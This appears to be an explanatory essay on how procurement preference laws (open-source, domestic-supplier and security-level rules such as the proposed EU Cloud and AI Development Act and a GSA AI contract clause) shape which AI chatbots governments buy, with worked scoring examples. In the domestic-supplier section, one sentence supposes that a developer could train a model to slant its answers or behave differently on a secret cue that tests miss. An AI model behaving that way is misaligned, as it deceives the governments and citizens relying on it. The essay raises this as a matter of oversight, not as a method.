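# Public procurement preference laws and the AI systems governments use

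## How governments buy AI, and where a legal preference enters

Public procurement is how governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. In the simplest case, a public body announces what it needs, any qualified firm may bid, and the best bid wins. A procurement preference is a legal rule that gives some products or suppliers an advantage in this process. Governments have used such rules to favour open-source software (software whose source code is available under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it), domestic suppliers, and products that hold an official security certificate. Legislators wrote most of these rules before large AI models existed. Public bodies now buy chatbots and other AI systems under these rules, so laws meant for office software and servers help determine which AI models governments use.

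Following a single purchase shows where a preference can act. Suppose a ministry wants its civil servants to have a chatbot that drafts letters, summarises files and answers questions about the ministry's own rules.

### From the stated need to the tender

The ministry begins by writing down what it needs, and the wording can narrow its choice of suppliers. Asking for "an assistant that runs on the ministry's own servers" rules out every supplier that sells its model only as an online service, while asking for "the assistant with the best results on reasoning tests" favours the largest commercial models. Either phrase can affect the choice more than a legal preference would.

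The ministry may also not need to run a full competition, because many governments keep standing agreements with suppliers they have already vetted. One example is the US Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buying agency, negotiates for other agencies to order from. A ministry that orders through such an agreement inherits whatever preferences the central buyer applied when it chose the suppliers and set the standard terms.

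If the ministry does run a competition, some preferences determine which bids it can consider. An exclusion bars a supplier or product because of a characteristic such as control by a particular foreign state, whatever the price or quality of the bid. A minimum requirement is a condition that a bid must meet before the ministry will consider it. A supplier can often meet one by moving its servers or paying for an audit. It usually cannot change its nationality, so a minimum requirement about ownership has much the same effect as an exclusion.

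The European Commission's proposed EU regulation, the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026), contains gates of this sort. All public bodies would have to use cloud services that meet at least the lowest of four "assurance levels", which grade a service's independence from states outside the EU. Bodies whose work helps preserve public order, such as police forces and courts, would need one of the three higher levels. Each member state, rather than the ministry itself, would carry out a risk assessment every two years and assign levels to public activities, so two ministries buying the same chatbot could face different gates.

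A gate does not limit price, so if only one bidder gets through, it can ask for almost anything. Legislators therefore tend to pair gates with a duty to justify, which lets the buyer choose a non-preferred product if it can show good reason. Under CADA the ministry could depart from the required level "on an exceptional basis" if no recognised service can do the job, if a similar tender in the past year drew no suitable bids, or if compliance would bring disproportionate cost. It could not create the first situation by writing its specification so narrowly that only its favourite product fits. The law firm Eubelius notes in its analysis, *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, that the proposal gives no figure for "disproportionate", whereas another recent EU proposal, the Industrial Accelerator Act, presumes that any cost difference above 25% is too much. The firm expects competitors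 to challenge buyers who use the exception.

A law can also impose a duty to justify without a gate. The ministry may then buy any product but must record why it passed over the preferred kind. The duty's effect depends on whether anybody reads the record.

### Comparing the bids

Suppose two bids for the chatbot qualify. Bid A offers a proprietary model for 100, and Bid B offers an open-weight model for 115. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which determine its behaviour), but the developer of this one has not fully published its training data and code. A would win on price alone.

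A price preference lowers the favoured bid's price by a set percentage for the comparison only. If supplier A bids 100 and the favoured supplier B bids 115, a 20% preference reduces B's price to 115 × 0.80 = 92 for the comparison, and B wins. The ministry still pays B the full 115, which is 15 more than A's bid.

A 20% preference can let the favoured bidder win with a price up to 25% higher than its rival's. If A bids 100 and the law takes 20% off B's price, B wins until its bid reaches 125, where its reduced price is 125 × 0.80 = 100. The preference matters only when B bids between 100 and 125, because B would win without it below 100 and loses despite it above 125. This limit can differ between countries with the same percentage, because some laws add it to the rival's price instead of taking it off the favoured one. Adding 20% to A's bid gives 120, so B's limit falls from 125 to 120.

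An award criterion instead gives a bid points. The ministry scores each admissible bid on several criteria and adds up the results. For example, it might give up to 50 points for price, 40 for quality and 10 for openness, and score price by a common formula: the lowest price divided by the bid's own price, times 50.

| | Points available | Bid A (price 100) | Bid B (price 115) |
|---|---|---|---|
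| Price | 50 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Quality | 40 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| Openness | 10 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| Total | 100 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

A leads B by 82 points to 76.5 before the openness row is added, but B wins by 1.5 points once it is. If the ministry had given the ten openness points to quality instead, A would have won by about five points.

Awarding points for openness can have the same effect as a price preference. If the bids tie on quality, A charges 100, and B takes all ten openness points while A takes none, B can charge up to 125 before it loses. This is the same ceiling as under the 20% price preference, because ten points are 20% of the fifty available for price. In general, when quality is tied, a favoured bid can cost as much as the rival's price divided by (1 − w/p), where w is its lead in openness points and p is the number of points for price. Ten points for openness can therefore be a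 mild preference or a very strong one, depending on how many points price carries. If price carries only 25, the same lead offsets a price of about 167.

This arithmetic shows a problem with one of CADA's provisions. Public bodies buying innovative cloud services and AI systems would have to score each bidder's contribution to a European cloud and AI ecosystem, yet the criterion must be "ancillary and not decisive". The recitals suggest a maximum of 15 points out of 120. Eubelius rightly objects that even this weight can decide an award, since no buyer knows in advance how close the bids will be. If price carried 60 of the 120 points under the formula above, a full 15-point lead would offset a price a third higher than the rival's. Read literally, "not decisive" would force the ministry to ignore the criterion whenever it would change the result. The recital suggests a looser meaning, that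 the criterion only has to weigh less than the technical and financial ones. A court may have to choose between the two readings.

### The running contract

After the ministry picks a winner, a preference can also apply as a contract term that the supplier must meet while the contract runs. These terms matter more for a chatbot than for most software, because the supplier can replace or retrain the underlying model from one month to the next. A year later, staff may be using a different version from the one the ministry tested before the award.

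GSA issued a contract clause with such terms in autumn 2026 (the "GSA clause"). According to K. Sophie Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause allows the government to run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend its use at any time. It also requires the contractor to report, within seven calendar days, any change that materially weakens the model's safety guardrails or degrades the accuracy of its answers.

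The firm that signs the contract often did not build the model. A systems integrator may supply the chatbot, a second company the model and a third the servers. A flow-down requires the main contractor to impose a term on its subcontractors. Without one, the ministry could have a contractual right to test the model, but the firm that signed the contract might have no power to allow the test. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the GSA clause requires the contractor to pass its terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model when it processes government data.

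A contract term can exclude bidders even though it looks neutral and binds whoever wins, because companies read the draft contract before they bid. If the contract requires government testing and a model's developer refuses it, an integrator that depends on that developer has to find another model or not bid, so the term works as a minimum requirement even though it isn't listed as one.

### Which part is "the software"?

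The chatbot in the example has at least six parts, which can come from different places on different terms. So far the example has treated them as one thing that is open or closed, domestic or foreign.

| Part | What it is in the ministry's chatbot | Source code in the ordinary sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | The page or app in which civil servants type | Yes |
| Serving code | The program that loads the model and computes its replies | Yes |
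| Weights | The learned numbers that determine what the replies are | No; a training process produced them |
| Training code | The programs that ran the training process | Yes |
| Training data | The text and other material that the model learned from | No |
| Hosting | The machines, and the company that runs them | No; it is a service |

A rule about source code suits conventional programs because the source code determines what they do. Programmers write it, the machine runs a translation of it, and anyone who has it can read what the program does, change it and rebuild it. The code people wrote for a chatbot explains relatively little of the chatbot's behavior. The same serving code may run hundreds of different models, which differ in their weights. Nobody wrote the weights, and they do not read like a program.

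A law that tells a ministry to prefer software with available source code leaves unclear what counts as source code in an AI system. A supplier could publish the interface and the serving code, keep the weights secret, and argue that all of the product's source code is open. A supplier of an open-weight model could argue that public weights are enough because the ministry can run and adapt the model itself, even though nobody outside the company can see how it was made. A strict reader might reject both arguments because the true source of a model is its training code and data. Each reading could give the contract to a different bidder. A preference for "domestic" software raises the same difficulty, because a local firm can host a foreign model on local machines.

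New legislation has not cleared this up. The European Commission took CADA's definition of software from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, and its definition of an open-source licence from another 2024 law, on the interoperability of public services. One of CADA's award criteria lists "software" and "models" side by side, which suggests that the drafters saw them as different, though the text never defines the difference. A recital classes online access to an AI system as a cloud service, but not the AI system itself or its underlying model. For the ministry's chatbot, CADA's minimum requirement would therefore apply to the hosting and delivery, while the model that composes the answers would matter only for the European contribution points.

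### The GSA clause and CADA

These two instruments recur throughout what follows, and they have very different legal standing.

The GSA clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is already in use. GSA published a first draft on 6 March 2026 together with an update of the Multiple Award Schedule (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). That draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), required contracting officers to insert the clause in every solicitation and contract for AI capabilities. A revised draft on 17 June narrowed the scope to large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, that process government data.

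After a second round of comments, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation instead of waiting for formal rulemaking. A class deviation lets an agency depart from its own purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts. The deviation took effect on 19 October 2026, though officers could use the clause before that date and may add it to existing contracts at their discretion. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. The final version covers chatbots, agents and document tools in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes in or comes out. It does not cover models that a contractor uses only inside its own business.

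CADA is not yet law. The Commission proposed it on 3 June 2026 as a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, must both approve it. Its purchasing rules would cover public bodies that buy cloud services and AI systems, whatever the value of the contract. On 11 November, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of Parliament had called for the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. The European Parliament's research briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November and reported that several European stakeholders supported it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory. The rules would apply one year after the act enters into force,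 so they could not cover a purchase before the very end of 2027, and 2028 or later is more likely.

It is disputed whether rules like these move contracts from one supplier to another. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that CADA as drafted is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up open-source European alternatives. But even a rule that did shift contracts could leave a ministry with a chatbot it cannot inspect, for example from a local firm that keeps its weights and test results private. The narrower question for each rule is therefore whether it leads governments towards AI systems whose development and behaviour they, or independent examiners, can check.

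## The case for preferring open-source software

Supporters of an open-source preference want public bodies to choose software they can read, change and take to another supplier. Three European organisations have set out the argument in detail. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) campaigns for people's right to control the software they use, and Open Future is a think tank that promotes shared digital resources. The Conseil National du Logiciel Libre (CNLL) represents more than 200 French open-source companies, which stand to win contracts under the laws it asks for.

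### What the advocates expect to gain

A ministry that holds a program's source code can have its own staff or a hired expert check how the program treats citizens' data or calculates a benefit. Without the code, it has to rely on outside tests and the supplier's word. The European Commission accepts this reasoning in CADA's recitals, which put auditability first among the benefits of open code. Singh and Warso (2026), in *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty*, a policy brief for Open Future, ask for more than a right to look. They want buyers to favour software that they have "the legal and practical ability to inspect, modify, maintain, and share" without the original supplier. "Practical" is the demanding word here, since a ministry can hold every line of a program and employ nobody who understands it. (Whether a chatbot's weights count as source code at all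 is a separate dispute.)

Open code also makes it easier for a customer to leave its supplier. Once a ministry's files, staff habits and other systems depend on a proprietary product, leaving becomes expensive and the supplier can raise its price. Any competent firm can maintain an open-source program, so the ministry can change firms and keep the software. Singh and Warso point out that anyone can download open-source software, so public bodies usually buy support, operation and customisation instead, and suppliers compete on those services. Changing firms is hard if only one company knows the program well, so Singh and Warso advise buyers to check whether several independent suppliers exist or realistically could. They also warn that a ministry can run open-source programs on a foreign company's cloud and still depend on that company.

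The argument for reusing software is mainly that it saves money. Suppose ten towns each pay a supplier 100 to write a program for handling building permits, for a total of 1,000. If the first town instead publishes its program and the other nine pay 20 each to adapt it, the total falls to 280. Actual savings depend on how similar the towns' procedures are and on someone maintaining the shared version.

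With its slogan "Public Money? Public Code!", launched in 2017, the FSFE argues on grounds of fairness as well as thrift that taxpayers should be able to use the software they pay for. This argument applies to software that the state pays someone to write, but it gives a ministry no reason to choose an existing open-source product over an existing proprietary one. To justify that choice, advocates need the arguments about inspection and dependence.

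In FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), policy manager Johannes Näder argues that the slogan must become a mandatory requirement in public tenders, and that moving even half of Europe's "€264 billion in public IT spending" to free software would strengthen the continent's independence. But that figure covers European spending on proprietary IT in general, not just public spending. According to CNLL's *European open source strategy* (2026), it comes from an April 2025 study by Astérès and Cigref. In *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*, on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, explains that the whole European economy spends this sum each year, mostly on American products. Public bodies control only part of it, so a procurement rule would move much less money than FSFE implies.

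### Duties to buy open source

Several countries have written a preference for open source into law. The table is ordered from the strongest duty to the weakest and covers only purchases. Quotations are English translations, except those from CADA.

| Rule | Who must act | Operative words | When a buyer may choose proprietary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador, code on the knowledge economy (2016) | Public sector | An "order of precedence" among kinds of software | When no higher-ranked kind meets the need |
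| Italy, Digital Administration Code, art. 68 | Public administrations | A "comparative evaluation", technical and economic | After a reasoned finding that public or open-source software cannot meet the need |
| France, Education Code, art. L. 123-4-1 (2013) | Public higher education | Free software is "used as a priority" | The article sets no procedure |
| Germany, E-Government Act, s. 16a (2024) | Federal authorities | "Should" buy open source "with priority" | In unusual cases |
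| France, Digital Republic Act, art. 16 (2016) | Administrations | "Encourage the use of free software and open formats" | Always |
| CADA, art. 41 (proposed) | The EU and its member states | "Take the necessary measures to encourage" | Always |

Ecuador's ranking is the strictest of these rules, but it rewards local services as well as openness. As enacted in 2016, the code put open-source software with substantial Ecuadorian services first, other software with mostly Ecuadorian services second, and open-source software without substantial Ecuadorian services third. A local firm's closed product could therefore outrank a foreign open-source one.

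Italy's article 68 requires an administration to compare software that public bodies already own, open-source software, cloud services, proprietary licences and combinations of these on criteria such as total cost, interoperability and security. It may take a proprietary licence only if the comparison shows, with reasons, that neither existing public software nor open source can adequately meet its needs. This sets a high threshold for justifying a proprietary licence, though an administration can lower it by describing its needs narrowly.

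Germany's federal rule uses the verb "should" (*soll*), which in German administrative law means that an authority must comply in ordinary cases and may depart from the rule only in unusual ones. The French act of 2016 requires much less. An official who buys a proprietary product under article 16 does not have to compare it with other products or write down a reason, so a losing open-source supplier would struggle to show that the official broke the law.

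CNLL wants governments to apply these national rules strictly and complains that they have never fully done so. All its examples come from France, such as the decision to host the country's health data platform on Microsoft's cloud. Purchasing data would be needed to measure the law's overall effect, which individual cases cannot show. If the complaint also holds for Italy, it weakens the case for CNLL's own programme, because Italy's article 68 already contains most of what CNLL wants from the EU.

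### Duties to publish public code

A law can require public bodies to publish the source code of software they commission, whichever supplier writes it, without requiring them to buy open-source software. Switzerland's federal law on electronic government, EMBAG (2023), does this. Article 9 requires federal authorities to disclose the source code of software they develop or commission, unless third-party rights or security reasons prevent it. A Swiss federal office could publish its own case-management program and run it on a proprietary database without breaching the article.

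Article 69 of Italy's Digital Administration Code requires an administration that owns software made to its specifications to release the source code under an open licence, with exceptions for public security, defence and elections. It also requires administrations to secure ownership of the software they commission unless that would cost too much. Without this second requirement, much commissioned software would escape the first, because a ministry cannot license code that its contractor still owns.

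CADA leaves that gap open. Under article 42, a public body that holds the intellectual property rights to software and chooses to release it for reuse would have to use a catalogue connected to the EU's Open Source Solutions Catalogue. The recitals confirm that the release is voluntary. CNLL says the late-May draft required administrations to release the software they buy or develop, and that the Commission reduced this to a rule about where to list it. It adds that contractors in Europe frequently keep the rights to publicly funded software, which would put that software outside article 42. Article 43 obliges the Commission to maintain the EU catalogue, which already exists, so it changes little.

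The Commission publishes some of its own code. Its *Commission boosts open and interoperable digital ecosystems* (2026) describes the Commission's internal open-source office and code.europa.eu, a platform where EU institutions develop open-source projects they hold the rights to. CADA would not require national ministries to do the same.

A publishing duty like Switzerland's would cover the custom interface of a ministry's chatbot and the program that connects the chatbot to the ministry's files. Other administrations could then reuse those parts, and may well find them useful. The supplier's underlying model would stay as closed as before, because the ministry neither wrote nor commissioned it.

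### The dispute over article 41

CADA's article 41, "Promoting open source solutions and open source first", would require the EU and the member states to take measures to encourage public bodies building their "cloud and AI ecosystem or stack" to use open standards and open-source components, and to help others reuse them. In doing so they would weigh what the software can do, how secure it is and what it costs overall, along with any other objective criteria that are relevant and properly justified.

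Article 41 requires governments to encourage buyers, but it leaves the buyers free to choose. A ministry that received a circular with such encouragement and then bought a proprietary chatbot would not have broken the article.

CNLL calls the result soft law. It objects that the duty covers only cloud and AI, that the closing list of considerations lets a buyer justify almost any decision afterwards, and that buyers need not carry out a documented assessment. It also notes that the French act of 2016, which it considers a failure, uses the same verb, "encourage". If anything, CADA is weaker than the French act, which places its duty on the administrations themselves, while article 41 places it on the governments above them. CNLL's description of the closing list as "derogations" is less accurate, because a derogation releases someone from an obligation and buyers have none here.

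The phrase "open source first" appears in the article's title but not in its body. SUSE, a European company that sells open-source software and support, still considers it progress that the operative part of a law names the principle. A court can use a title to help interpret an article, but not to add a duty that the article lacks. SUSE's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* concludes that the wording fails the company's test of a "binding and enforceable" rule. SUSE prefers article 7, under which every member state would have to include support for open cloud technology in its national strategy. That provision would shape government programmes but not individual tenders.

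SUSE proposes that public bodies determine whether a qualified open-source solution exists before spending money on proprietary software. They would document the assessment so that auditors could check it, and they would have to justify choices that create dependence. SUSE's *An Open Letter from Europe's Open Source Industry* asks for such an assessment in all public procurement of software and digital services, not only the cloud and AI systems that article 41 covers. CNLL wants public bodies to be obliged to buy open source, with a documented and auditable assessment whenever a buyer departs from that obligation. Warso and Irion recommend turning article 41 into an "open source first" rule. *Despite its good intentions, the European Commission is missing the opportunity* (2026), by the French free-software association April, accuses the Commission of refusing to defend a real principle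 of priority.

The Commission agrees with its critics about much of the problem. Open Future's *Beyond Open Source* notes that the EU's Open Source Strategy, which the Commission published alongside CADA, acknowledges that public bodies have historically designed tenders around proprietary products. The strategy proposes guidance on drafting tenders and evaluating bids. In a passage about the Commission's own software, quoted by CNLL, it justifies flexibility on the grounds that security, confidentiality or legal constraints can require other solutions. CADA's explanatory memorandum adds a general proportionality argument that the EU should choose the least intrusive measure that works.

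An earlier version of the plan went further, requiring buyers to assess whether open source was equivalent or superior to proprietary offers. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the evidence behind the Commission's proposals, rejected the impact assessment twice, though many of its reasons were unrelated to open source. In its first opinion, the Board asked about unintended consequences for cybersecurity, and in its second, it asked who would establish equivalence and how. Its third opinion was positive, but the Board still wanted a better account of the expertise buyers would need and of how the rule would work uniformly across the EU.

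The dates suggest that these questions alone did not end the assessment duty. The Board gave its approval on 8 May, when the measure was still in the plan, and CNLL dates the weakening of the text to between a late May draft and the adoption on 3 June. Recital 84 still mentions "obligations to conduct an open-source assessment", although no article on open source now contains one, so the drafters probably removed the duty late and overlooked the recital. It is not clear from these documents why they removed it, though the Board's doubts may have helped anyone inside the Commission who already opposed the duty.

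The Board's question about equivalence is a good one whatever its role, because the answer determines how strong a binding rule would be. If the ministry must choose open source only when it is equivalent or superior to the proprietary offer, the rule mainly breaks ties. SUSE's word "qualified" suggests that open source should win whenever it is good enough for the job, even if a rival is better. For a letter-drafting chatbot, an open-weight model that drafts competently but reasons less well than the best commercial model might be good enough without being equivalent. Someone has to settle which test applies, and what "good enough" means, before the tender opens, or the ministry can settle both afterwards in favour of the product it already likes.

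### Support costs, skills and unpaid maintainers

Free software still costs money to run. A ministry that switches has to move its files, rebuild connections to other systems, retrain staff and pay for support. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board criticised the Commission for leaving such transition costs out of its main calculations, although the criticism concerned the whole CADA package, which is mostly about cloud services.

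Singh and Warso reply that buyers should compare the total cost of ownership, including long-term licence fees and the cost of leaving. In the previous section's chatbot example, Bid A costs 100 and Bid B, the more open one, costs 115. If leaving A's system would cost the ministry 30, and leaving B's only 10 because another firm could take over the same software, the totals are 130 and 125, and B wins without any legal preference. If leaving A cost only 20, A would win by 120 to 125. The result can therefore depend on an estimate of costs that fall years later, and the bidders will dispute the estimate. The method also works against open source when the ministry first switches, because it has to pay to leave its present supplier. Advocates can fairly answer that the earlier proprietary purchase created that cost, but the ministry still has to find the money this year.

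Staff skills are a harder problem, as Singh and Warso largely concede. EU law already lets buyers score quality as well as price, but many rely mainly on price because they lack capacity and fear lawsuits over softer criteria. Many also lack the technical and legal staff to check whether suppliers keep their promises after the award. The brief proposes model clauses, stronger central purchasing bodies and certifiers who would verify openness on behalf of many buyers at once. CADA's article 44 would add a network of public open-source offices, which would meet at least twice a year, exchange experience and contribute to non-binding guidance. CNLL welcomes the network but complains that France effectively dismantled its own government open-source team in early 2024. Such a network can spread its members' existing knowledge, but a small town with no technical staff would still need someone to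 read the code or judge the bid.

The objection about maintainers is that a preference for open source could increase demand for the software while leaving the people who maintain it, some of them unpaid, short of resources. Singh and Warso argue that when public bodies buy support for an open-source program on price alone, a firm can win by bidding too low, relying on volunteers and never contributing its improvements to the shared project, which developers call "upstream". A firm that does contribute pays for work that its rivals get free.

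An award criterion for upstream contribution can offset the higher price of a firm that contributes. Suppose two firms bid to support the same program, one at 80 and the other at 90 because it pays developers to work on the common code. Under the earlier scoring formula, with 50 points for price, the cheaper firm gets 50 and the contributor 44.4. If quality is tied, the contributor wins with a six-point lead on upstream contribution. The criterion has to relate to the contract, so a promise to return the changes made for the buyer is easier to score than a firm's general reputation for contributing. CADA's mandatory European criteria would not favor the contributor, because they reward technology designed or developed in the EU and a closed European product could score full marks, although buyers may add criteria of their own.

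Singh and Warso also want the contract to require the winner to contribute to the common project during the work. They prefer this to making past contributions a condition of entry, which could keep small firms out. The project's maintainers may refuse a change that suits just one ministry, so a sensible term would require the supplier only to publish its changes and offer them to the project.

Public funding could also reach maintainers directly. The EU strategy includes a fund for maintaining important open-source software. The fund is part of a budget of €2 billion over seven years, which CNLL describes as public and private money combined. Buytaert calculates that the full €2 billion equals about three days of what Europe spends on American software.

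The advocates disagree about how a project should be run. Singh and Warso treat a variety of independent suppliers as a sign of lower risk, which favours programs that no single company controls. CNLL opposes requiring "open governance" in public tenders, arguing that this would exclude most European open-source publishers and benefit foundations that depend largely on money from American and Chinese technology companies. A ministry that follows CNLL's advice may end up with an open-source program that one European firm controls. The licence would let another firm take over the code, provided that firm has people who understand it.

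## The case for preferring domestic suppliers

Supporters of a domestic preference worry that a foreign government can order a supplier to stop serving a customer or to hand over the customer's data, whereas an open-source preference protects a ministry mainly from the supplier itself. Supporters also argue that public orders can build up a home industry, and that a government has more reason to trust a developer who answers to its own laws.

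### What a domestic supplier offers

An episode in June 2026 illustrates the argument about continuity. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. A ministry whose chatbot relied on one of those models would have lost the chatbot for almost three weeks, unless its contractor had a substitute ready. The Commission had proposed CADA nine days before the suspension, and Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* argues that the episode did more for the sovereignty agenda than any policy paper could have.

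A European supplier would have helped only if it did not depend on the same models. A local integrator reselling access to them would have lost that access on the same day. A ministry that had downloaded an open-weight model could have carried on using it, whatever the model's origin, because no foreign government can switch off a copy on the ministry's own servers, though the ministry might have had to do without later updates. Who holds the running copy therefore matters at least as much for continuity as the supplier's nationality.

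Protecting state data from foreign courts is a better reason to consider who owns the supplier. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad, so moving the servers to Europe does not remove the risk. A ministry can encrypt stored files and keep the key, so that the provider has nothing readable to hand over. Encryption works less well for a chatbot, because the provider's machines normally need the readable text to compute a reply. The European Commission gives such foreign laws as one of its main reasons for CADA. However, its explanatory memorandum relies on what the laws permit and cites no case in which a foreign court obtained a European ministry's data.

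The argument about home industry is based on European firms' loss of market share. By the Commission's figures, European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three non-EU companies control over 70%. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* gives the target as 30%. Government contracts would bring European firms customers and revenue, and the Commission expects private companies in regulated industries to copy the requirements that public buyers set. In the earlier example, the preference costs the ministry an extra 15, because it pays 115 for Bid B when it could have had Bid A for 100. That extra 15 is an investment if the favoured firms eventually win contracts without help, but otherwise it is a permanent subsidy.

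Whether a developer can be trusted is harder to judge, because it could train a model to slant its answers or to behave differently on a secret cue, and tests might not reveal it. A government can question a domestic developer's staff, search its offices and prosecute it, but it can often do the same to a foreign company's local subsidiary. CADA, for example, would let national authorities inspect the premises of cloud providers based in the EU, whoever owns them. A closed model is also no easier to examine when its developer is based locally. A developer is usually more exposed to pressure from its own government than from a foreign one, which matters if citizens will be asking the chatbot about that government.

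### China's price preference and approved lists

China has the simplest design. In autumn 2025 the State Council, its central government, issued a notice telling public buyers to take 20% off the price of domestic products when comparing them with foreign ones. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026. Against a foreign bid of 100, a domestic bidder can charge up to 125, as in the earlier calculation. Products qualify based on where they are made, so those from a foreign company's Chinese factory can qualify. The notice also provides for minimum shares of Chinese components, which the authorities are to set product by product over several years.

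Those tests suit computers and printers much better than they suit AI models, which have no factory or parts list. The preference may also make little difference for chatbots, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs in China, so a Chinese ministry chooses among Chinese models anyway.

China's lists of approved products are stricter. A state testing body, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, publishes lists of processors, operating systems and databases that it rates "secure and reliable", and procurement standards from late 2023 direct government buyers towards them. A foreign chipmaker can offset a 20% preference by cutting its price, but a lower price doesn't get its processors onto a list. The first list, published in December 2023, included no products from the American chipmakers Intel and AMD.

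### American policy and the bans on Chinese models

In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies how to buy AI in a memorandum known as M-25-22. It states a policy of buying American and of making the greatest possible use of AI developed and produced in the United States, so far as the law allows. The policy comes with no percentage, no points and no minimum requirement. An agency that chose a foreign model would not clearly breach it, and a losing American bidder would find little in it to rely on. The Buy American Act of 1933, which gives domestic goods a price advantage, has long exempted commercial information technology. (GSA's first draft of its AI clause also had an "American AI" rule, which raises the separate question of what makes a model American.)

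The policy does little to limit American agencies' choices as long as most of the leading commercial models are American. A European memorandum with the same preference for domestic suppliers would steer ministries away from most of those models.

Some American states have instead excluded particular Chinese models. In early 2025 Texas, New York and Virginia barred the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from government devices. DeepSeek's own app sends what users type to servers in China, so banning the app protects data directly. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, and an agency that ran them on its own servers would send nothing to China. The remaining objection would be distrust of how DeepSeek trained the model. A ban by name addresses both worries without any testing, but it can miss a similar model from a company it doesn't name, or a model adapted from DeepSeek's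 and released under a new label.

### Italy's preference for local data centres

Under article 5 of Italy's general AI law, Law 132/2025, the state should steer public purchasing platforms so that buyers favour AI suppliers who keep and process strategic data in data centres in Italy, with backup and recovery there too. Buyers should also favour models with high standards of transparency about their training. The article sets no points or price advantage for these qualities, and authorities must respect competition law, non-discrimination and proportionality.

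An American cloud company with a data centre in Milan can meet the location condition, so this preference offers little protection against an American court order or export control. The condition also puts a German company whose data centres are all in Germany at a disadvantage, although EU law protects that company from discrimination. This is hard to reconcile with the recitals of CADA, under which member states should ensure that data is not confined to a single EU country. The Chinese and American preferences have no equivalent to the part about training, but the article does not specify what a supplier has to disclose or who would check it.

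### CADA's four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list what a provider must show at each of the four assurance levels. The last row of the table gives the Commission's estimate of how public uses would divide among the levels. Agence Europe reports that this estimate rests on discussions with just three public authorities.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
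|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control from outside the EU | Allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Barred, except from "associated" countries | Barred |
| Staff | May include outside support, with safeguards | In the EU | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Customer data | In the EU unless the buyer requires otherwise | Same as level 1 | Same as level 1 | Sensitive data always in the EU |
| Software from non-EU companies | No code audit | Code audits of security-relevant parts, and a plan for replacing the vendor | Same as level 2 | No outside control over its development or maintenance |
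| Proof | Provider's own declaration | Independent audit | Independent audit | Independent audit |
| Estimated share of public uses | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |

Levels 1 and 2 admit companies under foreign control, and together they make up 90% of the estimated uses. CADA would therefore reserve only about a tenth of public uses for European-controlled providers. Sensitive systems may cost more than ordinary ones, so the share of spending could be higher. But a tenth of public uses can't by itself take European firms from 15% to 30% of the whole market. The Commission would also need private companies to choose European services, or public buyers to choose them where the law does not require it.

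A ministry may buy a service only if the service's level matches the level of the ministry's activity, and different bodies set the two levels.

The provider starts the process of getting its service recognised. At level 1 it assesses itself and sends a declaration to the authority of the member state where it has its main establishment. Small and medium-sized companies don't need that authority's approval. For the higher levels the provider chooses and pays an independent auditor, who must see its premises and relevant data and review the result every year. The national authority then has 60 days to examine the evidence, and the authorities of other member states have another 60 to object. If they cannot agree, the Commission decides. A recognised service goes into a public register, and its recognition is valid throughout the EU.

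The authority in charge of large American companies would probably be Ireland's or Luxembourg's, because they run much of their European business there. *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty*, from the London defence and security think tank RUSI, points out that many member states would have to build the capacity to audit and assess cloud services. A small national office could therefore decide for the whole Union whether a very large provider qualifies, and the main safeguard would be the other authorities' right to object.

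The member state first assesses whether the activity helps preserve public order, either in sectors such as energy, health and public administration or in areas such as defence, policing and justice. If so, the state chooses level 2, 3 or 4 according to the sensitivity of the data, the risk of unlawful foreign access and the consequences of an interruption. It reports the results to the Commission, which sets the method and can impose a different level if it finds the state's choice inadequate. A ministry that then has to change provider has at most 12 months to do so.

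### Warso and Irion's objections

An activity that fails the public-order question stays at level 1. Warso and Irion estimate that this covers around 70% of public activity, and object that nobody would assess those activities against the criteria for data sensitivity and foreign access. A school authority might hold health notes on thousands of children, yet education is not in the sector lists that CADA takes from EU cybersecurity law. The Commission defends the approach as proportionate because, it says, most public services do not need the highest levels. That is plausible for a museum's website, but under CADA the school authority would also stay at level 1, without anyone assessing its data.

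Warso and Irion also warn that the framework could end up limiting how high a level public bodies may require. The drafting partly supports this concern. The explanatory memorandum describes level 1 as a "minimum requirement", but article 30 says only that bodies outside the public-order group shall use services recognised at level 1. If the school authority chose to demand level 3, an American bidder could argue that the law gave it no reason to. Warso and Irion want the text to allow higher levels outside public-order activities.

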